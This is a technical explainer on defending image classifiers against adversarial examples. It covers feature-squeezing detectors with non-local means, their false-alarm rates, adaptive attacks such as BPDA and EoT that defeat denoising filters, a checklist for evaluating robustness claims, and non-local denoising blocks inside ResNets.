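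On ImageNet the joint detector caught 373 of 434 adversarial images, 19 more than the median filter alone, and ten of those 19 came from BIM. The 5-bit filter alone caught only one BIM image, even at a much lower threshold, so at least nine of the ten must be due to non-local means. This is a real improvement against one of the harder attacks, but it adds about two percentage points to the overall detection rate.

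The shared threshold may also reduce the filter's sensitivity. On CIFAR-10, non-local means (13-3-2) disturbs clean images so little that a threshold of 0.29 is enough when it is used alone, but in the joint detector its score has to exceed 1.14. Xu and colleagues expect separate thresholds to work better. One simple way to do this is to divide each filter's score by its own threshold before taking the maximum, then use clean images to set a new cut-off.

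The ImageNet gain also came with a false-alarm rate of 8.3%, well above the 5% target. Some of the excess may be chance, as there were only about 450 clean test images. Picking the combination with the most detections could have increased the excess, since a threshold that happens to be too low raises both detections and false alarms. The single filters' false-alarm rates on the test images are not published, so the joint detector's lead of 4.3 points may be partly due to a looser threshold.

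### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half of the images in these tests were adversarial. In most applications the share would be far smaller, so false alarms could easily outnumber real detections.

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 images are adversarial. The CIFAR-10 detector catches about 85 of them. It also rejects 4.93% of the 99,900 clean images, or about 4,925. Its precision, the share of rejected images that are adversarial, is 85/(85 + 4,925), or 1.7%.

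| Detector | 1 in 10 adversarial | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4.9% false alarms | 66% | 15% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.3% false alarms | 84% | 33% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet, 8.3% false alarms | 53% | 9% | 1.0% |

The middle row uses a stricter threshold, which Xu and colleagues set for another comparison. The detector caught 62% of successful attacks at that threshold. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, the original detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%, while still catching as many attacks, for half of its alarms to be real.

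Whether low precision matters depends on what happens after an alarm. It may be practical to run a second classifier on 5% of images but not to have a person inspect them. Xu and colleagues suggest that a drone could return to base after an alarm, which would be hard to accept if one in twenty clean images caused a false alarm.

They also suggest that an online service could use alarms to identify malicious users. This could work better than judging images one at a time, because a user who sends 100 clean images should cause about five alarms, while an attacker who sends 100 successful adversarial images would cause many more. An attacker may also submit many failed attempts while searching for one that works. The CIFAR-10 detector flagged 22% of failed adversarial images, but this figure is very uncertain because only 27 of the 1,100 attacks had failed, and the test half contained just some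 of those.

### Comparison with MagNet

*MagNet* (2017) presents a detector whose filter is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and then reconstruct it. Training the autoencoder requires no adversarial examples. One of the detector's tests measures how much the reconstruction differs from the input. Another compares the classifier's predictions for the two, as feature squeezing does.

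Xu and colleagues ran both detectors on their own adversarial images and adjusted the feature-squeezing thresholds until the false-alarm rates matched:

| Dataset | False alarms | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 79% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 62% | 50% |

The percentages are for successful attacks. MagNet was clearly better on handwritten digits, for which feature squeezing used rounding and a median filter but no non-local means. Feature squeezing did better on the colour photographs and doesn't need an autoencoder. However, the stricter threshold reduced feature squeezing's detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 85% to 62%.

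### Later tests with stronger attacks

The BIM images in the original CIFAR-10 test had a budget of only about 2 grey levels. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that retested eight detectors, used budgets of 8 and above. It kept the original CIFAR-10 combination of filters, including non-local means (13-3-2), and set the false-alarm rate at about 5%. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, also retested feature squeezing. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10, with a different network in each study:

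| Attack | Xu and colleagues | *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* | Bhusal and colleagues (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21% (ε = 4) | 29% (ε = 8) | 33% (ε = 8) |
| BIM | 55% (ε = 2) | 9% (ε = 8) | 3% (ε = 8) |
| BIM, ε = 16 | – | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| PGD, ε = 8 | – | 8% | 2% |
| PGD, ε = 16 | – | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| CW L∞ | 98–100% | 56% | 45% |

With ε = 16, the detector flags PGD images less often than clean ones. Bhusal and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Against PGD with ε = 8, feature squeezing had an AUC of 0.25 on their CIFAR-10 ResNet, 0.25 and 0.29 on two ImageNet networks, and 0.67 on CIFAR-100.

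A likely explanation is that PGD raises the wrong class's logit so far above the others that filtering barely changes the probabilities. Suppose a classifier has two classes. If an adversarial image's wrong logit leads by 15 and filtering cuts the lead to 8, the wrong class still has a probability of 99.97% and the score is only 0.0007. A clean image whose lead falls from 2 to 0.5 gets a score of 0.52. The filter changes the adversarial image's logits far more, but softmax probabilities barely change when one logit is far ahead.

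An attacker who is unaware of the detector can therefore evade it by using more of the budget. Flagging unusually low scores as well would work poorly, because most clean images also score close to zero.

Comparing logits avoids the problem with softmax. Bhusal and colleagues' own detector adds random noise to the image, then measures the change in the logits and in a map of which pixels influenced the prediction. It had an AUC of 0.83 against PGD with ε = 8 on the same CIFAR-10 ResNet. A defender could try comparing logits before and after non-local means, although none of these studies tested that.

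Computing the attack on a different network makes some attacks easier to detect and others harder. In the 2021 review, computing PGD images with ε = 8 on a substitute CIFAR-10 network raised detection from 8% to 46%. With ε = 16, detection rose from 0.2% to 15%, probably because the transferred images don't end up as far inside the wrong class. For CW L∞ images, however, detection fell from 56% to 30%. Attackers who know about the detector are harder to defend against because they can look for images that get the same wrong label with and without filtering, as *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) demonstrated.

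Recent papers still use feature squeezing as a baseline, but not always with non-local means. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses only a 2 × 2 median filter and allows a false-alarm rate of 20%. At that rate, if one image in 1,000 were adversarial, only about one alarm in 200 would be real, even if the detector caught every attack. *KoALA* (2025) reports low detection rates for feature squeezing against FGSM and CW on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of only 2, so the method can miss many attacks even when perturbations are small.

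## Testing the filter against an attacker who knows about it

A test with an unaware attacker measures how often a filter repairs images not designed to survive it. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue that security against such an attacker is not useful. Carlini had helped to define the unaware attacker in earlier work, but only as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences fail even against it. A serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Even a black-box attacker may know which defence it is and lack only its exact parameters.

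Researchers still publish tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence, and some label them as such. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked models that choose where to click on a screenshot. Fixed JPEG compression or blurring cut the success of their untargeted attack from about 74% to between 13% and 21%. They call this test non-adaptive and leave adaptive defences to future work.

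Adding a filter changes which images fool the classifier, but some still do, as Stalder and colleagues show for a smooth filter. Near a clean image, the filter acts on a small perturbation roughly like a matrix J. To get a perturbation a past the filter, an attacker can therefore add J⁻¹a to the image, which the filter turns into a. If the filter shrinks every perturbation to a quarter of its size, the attacker has to start with one four times as large. That may not be much of an obstacle, because Niu and colleagues' undefended network kept only 0.5% accuracy under PGD with ε = 1. If the filter erases some perturbations completely, J has no inverse, and the attacker has to use perturbations that the filter doesn't erase.

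### The gradient of non-local means

To attack the filter and classifier together, PGD needs to know how the loss changes with each pixel of the unfiltered image. The filter's formula supplies the missing part. Let a(q) be pixel q's share of the total weight and y the new value of the target pixel p, so that y = Σ a(q)v(q). With σ = 0 and a fixed own weight of 1, the derivative of y with respect to any pixel value v(k) is

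∂y/∂v(k) = a(k) − (1/h²) Σ a(q) (v(q) − y) ∂d²(p, q)/∂v(k)

The first term is the pixel's direct contribution to the average. The second term appears because changing v(k) also changes the patch distances and so the weights. For a pixel at position j in the target patch, ∂d²/∂v(k) is (2/N)(v(p + j) − v(q + j)). For the matching pixel in the candidate's patch, the sign is reversed. If a pixel lies in both patches, the two contributions are added.

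In the earlier row of pixels, the target patch is (52, 48, 200), candidate A's patch is (50, 50, 198) and h = 4. The target has 56% of the weight and A has 44%. Raising the target pixel by a small amount raises the output by 0.60 times that amount. Of this, 0.56 comes directly from the target pixel, and 0.04 comes from the target now resembling A more closely, which gives A's brighter pixel more weight.

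The attacker can also control the weights through pixels that aren't in the average. Raising a pixel value from 200 to 210 cuts A's weight from 0.78 to 0.04 and lowers the output from 48.9 to 48.1, so the filter almost stops working at the pixel being filtered.

The derivative is undefined at a few points, such as where d² equals the noise allowance 2σ². Ordinary neural networks have similar points, and their software uses the slope on one side. If every other weight rounds to zero, the filter returns the target pixel unchanged and the derivative is 1. Networks that contain a version of non-local means, such as those in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, are trained in the usual way, which requires gradients to pass through it.

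A tester can write a differentiable copy of the filter in any deep-learning library by using the method that handles one shift at a time, because the library can differentiate every step. Memory is the main difficulty. For a 224 × 224 colour image and a 21 × 21 window, storing one 32-bit number for each pixel value at each shift takes about 265 MB, and the library may keep several such arrays. With an 11 × 11 window, each array needs about 73 MB.

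### How the gradient changes the attack

Suppose three pixels match one another equally well, so the filter replaces each with the average of all three. Suppose also that the averaging weights stay fixed, and that the loss changes by 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2 per grey level added to the three filtered pixels.

| Attacker | Change to the pixels | Change after the filter | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware, no filter in place | +ε, −ε, +ε | – | 1.0ε |
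| Unaware, filter in place | +ε, −ε, +ε | +ε/3 each | 0.2ε |
| Adaptive | +ε, +ε, +ε | +ε each | 0.6ε |

The gradient through the filter is the average of the classifier's gradients, which is 0.2 at all three pixels. Just by following this gradient, the adaptive attacker moves all three pixels in the same direction and produces the repeated pattern that non-local means can't remove.

The filter still weakens the attack in this example, and the effect is stronger when the gradients of matching pixels disagree more. Suppose 21 pixels match one another and the loss is equally sensitive to each, but with random signs. On average, the filter would leave the unaware attack with 5% of its unfiltered effect and the adaptive attack with 18%. To restore the full effect, the adaptive attacker would need a perturbation about six times as large, so an attack that needs ε = 1 without the filter would need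 about 6, which is within the usual budget of 8. Few pixels in a photograph have 20 equally good matches, and the gradients at similar patches probably agree to some extent, so most real cases should be easier for the attacker.

### When the code gives no gradient

OpenCV's filter runs outside the deep-learning library and returns whole grey levels, so a standard attack can't obtain its gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say that a defence that blocks gradient-based attacks in this way relies on "obfuscated gradients". In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and circumvented seven.

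The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways a defence can make gradients unusable to an attacker. It may make the calculation non-differentiable or numerically unstable, as OpenCV's rounding does. It may be random, so the gradient differs on each run. Or it may repeat a calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows without limit.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with the first problem. The attacker runs the real filter g to get the filtered image, but substitutes a differentiable function when calculating the gradient. As *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense* (2021) explains, the attacker can then use the estimated gradient in PGD. For a filter that returns an image similar to its input, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which gives the update

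x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇J at g(x)))

α is the step size, and the clipping keeps x within the budget. If filtering changes a pixel from 100 to 97, the attacker finds the direction in which the loss rises at 97 and moves the original pixel in that direction, to 101 or 99.

Even this crude version can defeat image filters. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that BPDA reduced an Inception-v4 classifier's accuracy to 1% with JPEG compression and 0% with total variation minimisation, although both defences kept 74% on clean images. *Investigating Image Applications Based on Spatial-Frequency Transform and Deep Learning Techniques* (2020) describes an attack that used the identity as the substitute for wavelet denoising. Accuracy dropped sharply once the attack had enough steps and a larger budget.

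The identity, however, is a poor substitute for non-local means. In the three-pixel example, it would give the changes +ε, −ε, +ε, the same as the unaware attacker's. A defence could therefore appear to survive BPDA simply because the tester ignored the averaging. The differentiable copy is a much better substitute because it differs from OpenCV's filter only in rounding and perhaps in colour conversion.

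*Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (2018) presents a related shortcut, the filtered gradient attack, which denoises the gradient before taking its sign. This makes the perturbation smoother and more likely to pass through the filter. For non-local means, a tester could average the gradient over matching patches, using weights computed from the image.

*Countering Adversarial Examples* reports 60% accuracy under BPDA for a defence that uses five different transformations with several models. The paper says the defence worked because no single differentiable function could approximate all five transformations. But the identity function approximates any transformation that changes an image only slightly, and an attacker can also use a separate substitute for each transformation and combine their gradients. The 60% may therefore reflect a weak attack.

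### Running the test

The following test suits a filter placed before a classifier:

1. Fix the whole system, including resizing, filter settings and rounding, and choose the budget.
2. Write a differentiable copy of the filter. Compare its output with the deployed filter's on clean and perturbed images, and check some derivatives by changing one pixel slightly.
3. Run PGD on the classifier without the filter. With ε = 8, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network should fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, the attack needs fixing first.
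4. Run PGD on the whole defence, with the deployed filter producing the image and the copy supplying the gradient. A hundred steps from each of five random starting points is a reasonable beginning. Repeat the attack with the identity as the substitute.
5. Add the images from the unaware attack, and run an attack that needs no gradients on some of the images.
6. Save every adversarial image with 8 bits per channel and pass it through the deployed system. Count an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly after every attack.
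7. Double the number of steps and see whether accuracy still falls. Then raise the budget until it reaches zero.

For the fifth step, *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense* uses HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the labels the system returns and gets stronger with more queries. If it fools the system on images where PGD failed, the gradients were misleading.

An attack against a detector succeeds only if the unfiltered image gets a wrong label and its score stays below the threshold. The attack can push the filtered and unfiltered predictions towards the same wrong class and add a penalty for any score above the threshold.

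An attack on a randomised defence needs to average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT). Averaging 20 draws reduces the random part of the gradient by a factor of 4.5, compared with 1.4 for two draws. The evaluator also needs to test the final image several times, because it may fool the classifier on one run and fail on the next.

### Attacks on feature squeezing

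He, Wei and colleagues adaptively attacked feature squeezing in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They used the L2 version of the CW attack on up to 100 correctly classified images from each dataset. They wrote a TensorFlow version of the median filter and attacked it together with the classifier. To attack rounding, they ran the attack on the network without rounding, checked after every step whether the rounded image was also misclassified, and restarted several times.

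They found an adversarial version of every image for each defence in the table below, which gives the average L2 distance in grey levels. Rounding is to 1 bit on MNIST and 3 bits on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 352 | 55 |
| Median 2 × 2 | 400 | 52 |
| Rounding | 984 | 241 |
| Detector with both filters | 1,214 | 153 |

On CIFAR-10, the median filter did not make the attack any harder, although the same kind of filter had restored more than 80% of labels in Xu and colleagues' tests with CW attacks designed without knowledge of it. Rounding required a perturbation more than four times as large, but the distance of 241 is only about 4 grey levels per value if spread evenly.

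The detector also failed on CIFAR-10. The adversarial images had an average score of 0.168, while the clean images averaged 0.225. A detector that flags large differences between predictions would therefore have rated the adversarial images as less suspicious, on average, than the clean ones.

On MNIST the perturbations were much larger. He and colleagues describe the distortion as very small, but 1,214 corresponds to about 43 grey levels per pixel. Xu and colleagues made a similar objection when they ran the attack on a newer version of their detector. The success rates depended on the target and on how much the attacker could change:

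| Test on MNIST | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited change | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Perturbation clipped to ε = 77 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random cut-off, unlimited change | 17% | 16% | 8% |
| Random cut-off, attacker prepares for three cut-offs | 47% | 35% | 29% |

A budget of 77 grey levels is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a limit, the largest change in a successful image averaged more than 200 grey levels, and many of the images looked obviously wrong. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall from 100% to 68% to a different network and a lower detection threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076.

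The 1% figure is weak evidence of security. Xu and colleagues ran the attack without limiting the size of its perturbations, then clipped them to the budget. An attack that searched within the budget from the start might have succeeded more often. Rounding to black or white still protects digit images, because few of their pixels lie within 77 grey levels of the midpoint. This protection doesn't extend to non-local means on colour photographs.

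In the random version, the rounding cut-off varied around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.0625. This cut the success rate of untargeted attacks to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 raised it to 47%. When the target was the least likely class, the prepared attacker did slightly better than the original attacker had done without randomness. The perturbations also grew larger.

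None of these attacks included non-local means. Xu and colleagues restricted their adaptive test to MNIST because they had no TensorFlow version of the filter, and He and colleagues attacked only rounding and median filters. Neither group ran an adaptive test on the detectors that Xu and colleagues recommended for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which use the non-local filter, so their results don't show whether the filter is hard to attack.

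Combining non-local means with other filters may also help less than it seems. Warren He and colleagues combined three unrelated detectors for CIFAR-10 and defeated the combination with images at an L2 distance of 46 from the originals, compared with 28 for the unprotected network. Images made to evade one detector often evaded the others as well, in up to 96% of cases.

### Attacks on denoisers

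Athalye and Carlini tested two ImageNet classifier defences that include denoising. Pixel Deflection, by Prakash and colleagues, swaps pixels before denoising. The High-level representation Guided Denoiser uses a trained network to clean the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 4 grey levels, a stricter limit than those in the original papers.

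| Defence | Attack | Accuracy | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Deflection | PGD with BPDA | 0% | 97% |
| High-level representation Guided Denoiser | PGD | 0% | 100% |

Pixel Deflection is random, so Athalye and Carlini counted a targeted attack as successful only if the classifier gave the chosen label in nine runs out of ten. The guided denoiser was even easier to attack. It is a differentiable network, so PGD worked without modification. Its designers had claimed robustness only against attackers who didn't know about it.

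These results matter for non-local means because both defences had looked strong against attackers who didn't know about them. The results don't test the filter itself, which computes its weights by a different rule. But an attacker can use its gradients too, and nothing in its formula suggests it would be harder to attack than a trained denoiser.

An attack may still work if only part of its perturbation gets through a denoiser. Niu and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of perturbations, both directly and inside an autoencoder. In the autoencoder, they subtracted the clean image's code from the adversarial image's code and deleted part of the difference. Against PGD, deleting a quarter of the difference barely improved accuracy, and deleting three quarters raised it to only about 48%, compared with 79% on clean images.

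No real denoiser has access to the exact perturbation, and the attacks in these experiments were not designed to survive denoising. An adaptive attacker can choose which part of the perturbation remains after denoising.

### Random filters and added noise

A defender can vary the filter from one image to the next, for example by choosing h at random. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a more elaborate version, the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019. BaRT applies a random selection of transformations, including JPEG compression, added noise, colour changes and denoising, in random order with random settings. The original tests included an attack that combined BPDA with EoT.

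Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the BPDA attack used to evaluate BaRT was ineffective and probably overestimated the defence's robustness. They then searched for the transformations and settings that would make the strongest defence of this type. The resulting defence was still not robust on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training with their new attack made it much more robust.

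Results from a mixture like BaRT can't show how well a single denoising filter works, because any protection might come from the other transformations or from the randomness. A test of non-local means needs to evaluate the filter alone, the randomness alone and the two together.

Stalder and colleagues made this comparison for the bilateral filter, which is the closest local relative of non-local means. They preprocessed the images in both training and testing, with ten bilateral filters each time, except that the last defence in the table used 50 in testing. The noise had a standard deviation of about 46 grey levels. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with a budget of about 8:

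| Preprocessing | Clean | APGD | PGD with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bilateral filters | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
| Noise, then bilateral filters | 67.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 |
| Noise, then more bilateral filters | 67.4 | 47.3 | 30.8 |

APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The bilateral filters alone gave the classifier almost no protection. They helped more when noise was added first, but this combined defence looked much stronger under APGD than under EoT. Much of its apparent strength must therefore have come from randomness in the gradients, which hindered the attack. Even the EoT results may overstate the defence's strength, because Stalder and colleagues averaged only two random draws per step.

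They also added the preprocessing to large networks with adversarial training. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks, and its EoT version accounts for randomness in the defence. The last two rows show published networks without the preprocessing.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | EoT AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 90.1 | 64.4 | – |
| WRN-28-10 with preprocessing | 90.5 | 73.1 | 70.9 |
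| WRN-82-12 with preprocessing | 90.1 | 74.3 | 73.0 |
| Published WRN-82-12 | 93.0 | 71.4 | – |
| Best published network | 93.7 | 73.7 | – |

Preprocessing still raised the smaller network's accuracy by 6.5 points under the EoT attack. The largest network beat the best published one by 0.6 points under ordinary AutoAttack but fell 0.7 points behind it under the EoT version. The published network isn't random, so its ordinary AutoAttack score is the right baseline in both cases. Both gaps are small, since each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points even with 10,000 test images. The preprocessing network needed far less training but was 3.6 points less accurate on clean images.

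Stalder and colleagues designed another attack that leaves out the noise and takes gradients through the bilateral filters alone. Under this attack, their defence still gave some improvement, but its advantage at high budgets was no longer especially large, and they suspect that the filters had been hiding gradients. The attack assumes that the noise averages out to zero after filtering, which is only approximately true because the filter's weights depend on the noise. It also took just ten steps, so a stronger attack might reduce the improvement further.

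On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the filters seemed more useful. They raised accuracy from 10.9% to 27.0% under APGD with a budget of about 4. But the attack used only ten steps and failed on 11% of images even without a defence. Using noise alone as the defence gave 38.2% accuracy, and adding the filters did not improve on that.

Some defences replace the bilateral filter with a trained denoiser. In diffusion purification, the system adds random noise to an image and a neural network removes it over many small steps, ideally along with the adversarial perturbation. This combines two of the causes listed in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, because the gradient is random and has to pass through a long series of network evaluations. A fair test therefore needs EoT and gradients through the whole series. If the tester skips some steps to save memory, the measured accuracy is only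 an upper limit, as it is with a poor BPDA substitute.

### Checklist for a claimed result

- The attack should include the filter. The claim should name the function that supplied the filter's gradient, and an attack that used only the identity is not enough for non-local means.
- The same attack should reduce an ordinary, undefended network to almost zero accuracy at the stated budget. If 11% of images survive without a defence, some of the images that survive with one may owe nothing to it.
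- More steps or a larger budget should never make the attack less successful, apart from small random differences. Accuracy under PGD should not exceed accuracy under FGSM.
- The accuracy must be possible. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* reports over 86% under BPDA with 1,000 steps and a budget of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn every image the same shade of grey, after which no classifier could beat guessing, so the attack must have failed.
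- Images from an unaware attack, or from an attack without gradients, should not fool the system more often than the adaptive attack does.
- If the defence is random, the claim should state how many draws the attacker averaged and how many trials decided whether an image was robust.
- The attack should search within the budget, and the budget should come with its scale. Clipping finished perturbations doesn't count.
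- For a detector, the result should include the false-alarm rate and an attack that tries to keep the score below the threshold.
- The filter's benefit is the difference from the same classifier without it, under the strongest attack on each. A network with adversarial training may owe nearly all its robust accuracy to the training.
- A local filter with the same clean accuracy should have faced an equally strong attack. Otherwise the result can't show that searching for distant patches was worth the extra computation.

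## Non-local averaging inside the network

A pixel filter acts on a perturbation while it is still small. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Cihang Xie and colleagues instead filtered the feature maps inside the network, where the perturbation's effects are much larger. They combined the filter with adversarial training, so a fair measure of the filter's effect compares the network with the same one trained in the same way without it.

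### Noise that grows from layer to layer

The budget limits how far an attacker can move each pixel, but it puts no such limit on the features the network computes from them. Small changes add up within each layer, as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the next layer starts from the larger change.

Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a digital clock that a ResNet-50 labelled "space heater" after an attack with ε = 16. In a feature map from the middle of the network, the clean photograph produces activity mainly on the meaningful parts of the image, while the adversarial version also produces activity in areas unrelated to the clock. Other photographs show the same pattern.

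The evidence for feature noise consists of pictures of feature maps. Xie and colleagues found the noise hard to measure because adding a filter or changing the training method also changes the size and distribution of all the features. In their maps, much of the stray activity disappears after filtering, but a cleaner-looking map doesn't guarantee a correct label.

### The denoising block

The denoising block processes a feature map in three steps:

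1. It replaces the feature vector at each position i with a weighted mean of the vectors at all positions j:

   yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ

2. It applies a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the vector at every position by the same learned matrix W. This can rescale and mix the channels but doesn't combine different positions.
3. It adds the result to the original features:

   zᵢ = xᵢ + W yᵢ

The addition in step 3 is called a residual connection. It preserves detail that averaging would remove, and W controls how much the averaged features change the original ones.

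Xie and colleagues tried two kinds of weight. The Gaussian version uses f = exp(θ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)/√d), where d is the number of channels and θ and φ are learned 1×1 convolutions. C is the sum of the weights, which makes this a softmax over positions. The dot-product version uses f = xᵢ·xⱼ, sets C to the number of positions, and has no learned parameters in the averaging step.

An example feature map has three positions and two channels. Positions A and B belong to the same object, and the 1 in A's second channel is noise. In this example, θ and φ leave the vectors unchanged.

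| Position | Feature vector | Dot product with A | Gaussian weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 10 | 0.668 |
| B | (3, 0) | 9 | 0.329 |
| C | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.002 |

The Gaussian average at A is (2.99, 0.67), so the noise falls by a third. The dot-product version gives (19, 4.67). Its values are larger because its weights don't sum to 1, but the second channel falls from 33% to 25% of the first.

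The residual connection then adds some of the noise back. If W halves the Gaussian average, the block's output is (4.50, 1.34), and the second channel is still 30% of the first. Training can find a better W, such as one that subtracts part of the average from a noisy channel.

### From patches to feature vectors

Non-local means compares patches because a single pixel value contains little information about its surroundings. A feature vector already summarises a region of the image, so the block can compare single vectors. These regions grow with depth, and near the end of the network each vector may depend on most of the image.

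The Gaussian weights are closely related to those of the pixel filter. The squared distance between two feature vectors is

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2xᵢ·xⱼ

If all the vectors had the same length and θ and φ left them unchanged, the normalised weights would be the same as those from exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/h²) with h² = 2√d, which is 32 for 256 channels. In a real network the vectors differ in length, and training determines which differences matter through θ and φ, so the designer does not choose h. Xie and colleagues found that the Gaussian version needs these learned transformations but the dot-product version works well without them.

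The Gaussian version is also closely related to self-attention, the central operation in transformers. Self-attention normally applies another learned transformation to the vectors before averaging them, but the denoising block averages the features themselves. Each channel of the average therefore still corresponds to the same channel of the input.

Searching every position is feasible because feature maps are small. For a 224 × 224 image, the four stages of a ResNet produce maps of 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 positions. The largest map requires 9.8 million comparisons and the smallest 2,401, whereas a pixel filter that searched the whole image would need 2.5 billion. The difference between local and non-local filters also shrinks with depth, because a 3 × 3 window covers 9 of 3,136 positions in the largest map but 9 of 49 in the smallest.

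### Gains from the blocks and from adversarial training

Xie and colleagues added one block at the end of each stage of a ResNet-152 and trained the whole network on ImageNet, using only adversarial images. They generated these images before each weight update with 30 steps of PGD at ε = 16, aiming at a randomly chosen wrong class. PGD started from the clean images in one batch in five and from random points within ε of them in the rest. Training a ResNet-152 without the blocks took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

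They tested the networks on 50,000 images with the same kind of attack and up to 2,000 steps. The blocks are differentiable, so the attack could compute gradients through them, as adaptive attacks on pixel denoisers do. Any wrong label counted as an error, even if it wasn't the target. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
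| ResNet-152 with four non-local blocks | 65.3 | 55.7 | 42.6 |
| Gain from the blocks | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The paper's abstract compares the 55.7% with an earlier result of 27.9% under a 10-step attack. The earlier result came from adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training, on a different network. Without the blocks, the paper's network already achieved 24.6 points of the 27.8-point improvement. Replacing a ResNet-101 with a ResNet-152 added 2.8 points, nearly as much as the 3.2 points the blocks added.

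An ordinarily trained network would score close to zero under such an attack, so adversarial training accounts for more than 90% of the final robust accuracy. The gain from the blocks is still too large to be a sampling error, because with 50,000 images each score has a standard error of about 0.2 points. But a second training run might give a somewhat different gain, and Xie and colleagues report repeated runs only for ordinary training.

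The blocks improved accuracy on clean images almost as much as accuracy under attack. Under a 10-step attack, the network kept 84% of its clean accuracy without the blocks and 85% with them. Under a 2,000-step attack, it kept 63% and 65%. Most of the gain under attack could therefore come from better classification in general, and only a small part from losing fewer images to the attack.

This clean-image gain appears only with adversarial training. When Xie and colleagues trained the networks on clean images, the ResNet-152 reached 78.9% and the non-local blocks added only 0.17 points. Blocks without a filter added 0.15. Xie and colleagues suggest that the blocks have little noise to remove because feature noise appears only when the network classifies adversarial images. That doesn't explain why the blocks improve an adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images. Perhaps they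 make it easier to learn from adversarial images, which also helps on clean ones. With the blocks, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 13.8 points instead of 16.6.

The benefit of the averaging also depends on the rest of the block. Removing the 1×1 convolution lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 52.1% against a 10-step attack and from 45.5% to 36.8% against a 100-step attack. The plain ResNet-152, which has no denoising blocks, kept 39.2% even against a 2,000-step attack, so blocks without the convolution were worse than none. Without the residual connection, the network failed to train.

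### Local and non-local filters on features

Xie and colleagues tested whether averaging over all positions matters by replacing the non-local average with a 3 × 3 mean, median or bilateral filter. They also trained one network with four ordinary residual blocks and another with four empty blocks, which contain the 1 × 1 convolution and the residual connection but no filter. The empty blocks have as many parameters as the mean, median and dot-product blocks.

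Under white-box attacks of up to 100 steps, all the filters did better than the plain network, the empty blocks and the ordinary residual blocks. Even the mean filter helped, although it blurs the features indiscriminately. The Gaussian non-local version did best, slightly better than the dot-product version. Filtering therefore helped more than extra parameters alone, but much of the benefit didn't require comparing distant positions.

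The local filters lost this advantage in a black-box test. Xie and colleagues used the five strongest attack programs from the 2017 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), with a budget of 32. They counted an image as correct only if the network labelled all five adversarial versions correctly.

| Added to ResNet-152 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.1% |
| Four empty blocks | 44.1% |
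| Four local blocks | 43.6–44.4% |
| Four non-local blocks, dot product | 46.2% |
| Four non-local blocks, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| Gaussian blocks after every residual block | 49.5% |

The local blocks did no better than the empty ones, while the non-local blocks gained a further 2.1 to 2.3 points. This is the clearest evidence that distant positions are useful, but the attackers in this test couldn't compute gradients through the network. In the harder white-box test, the local blocks helped too.

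The 49.5% in the last row lacks a proper control. This version has 50 denoising blocks, one for each residual block in ResNet-152. Xie and colleagues didn't train a network with 50 empty blocks for comparison, even though four empty blocks had already added a percentage point.

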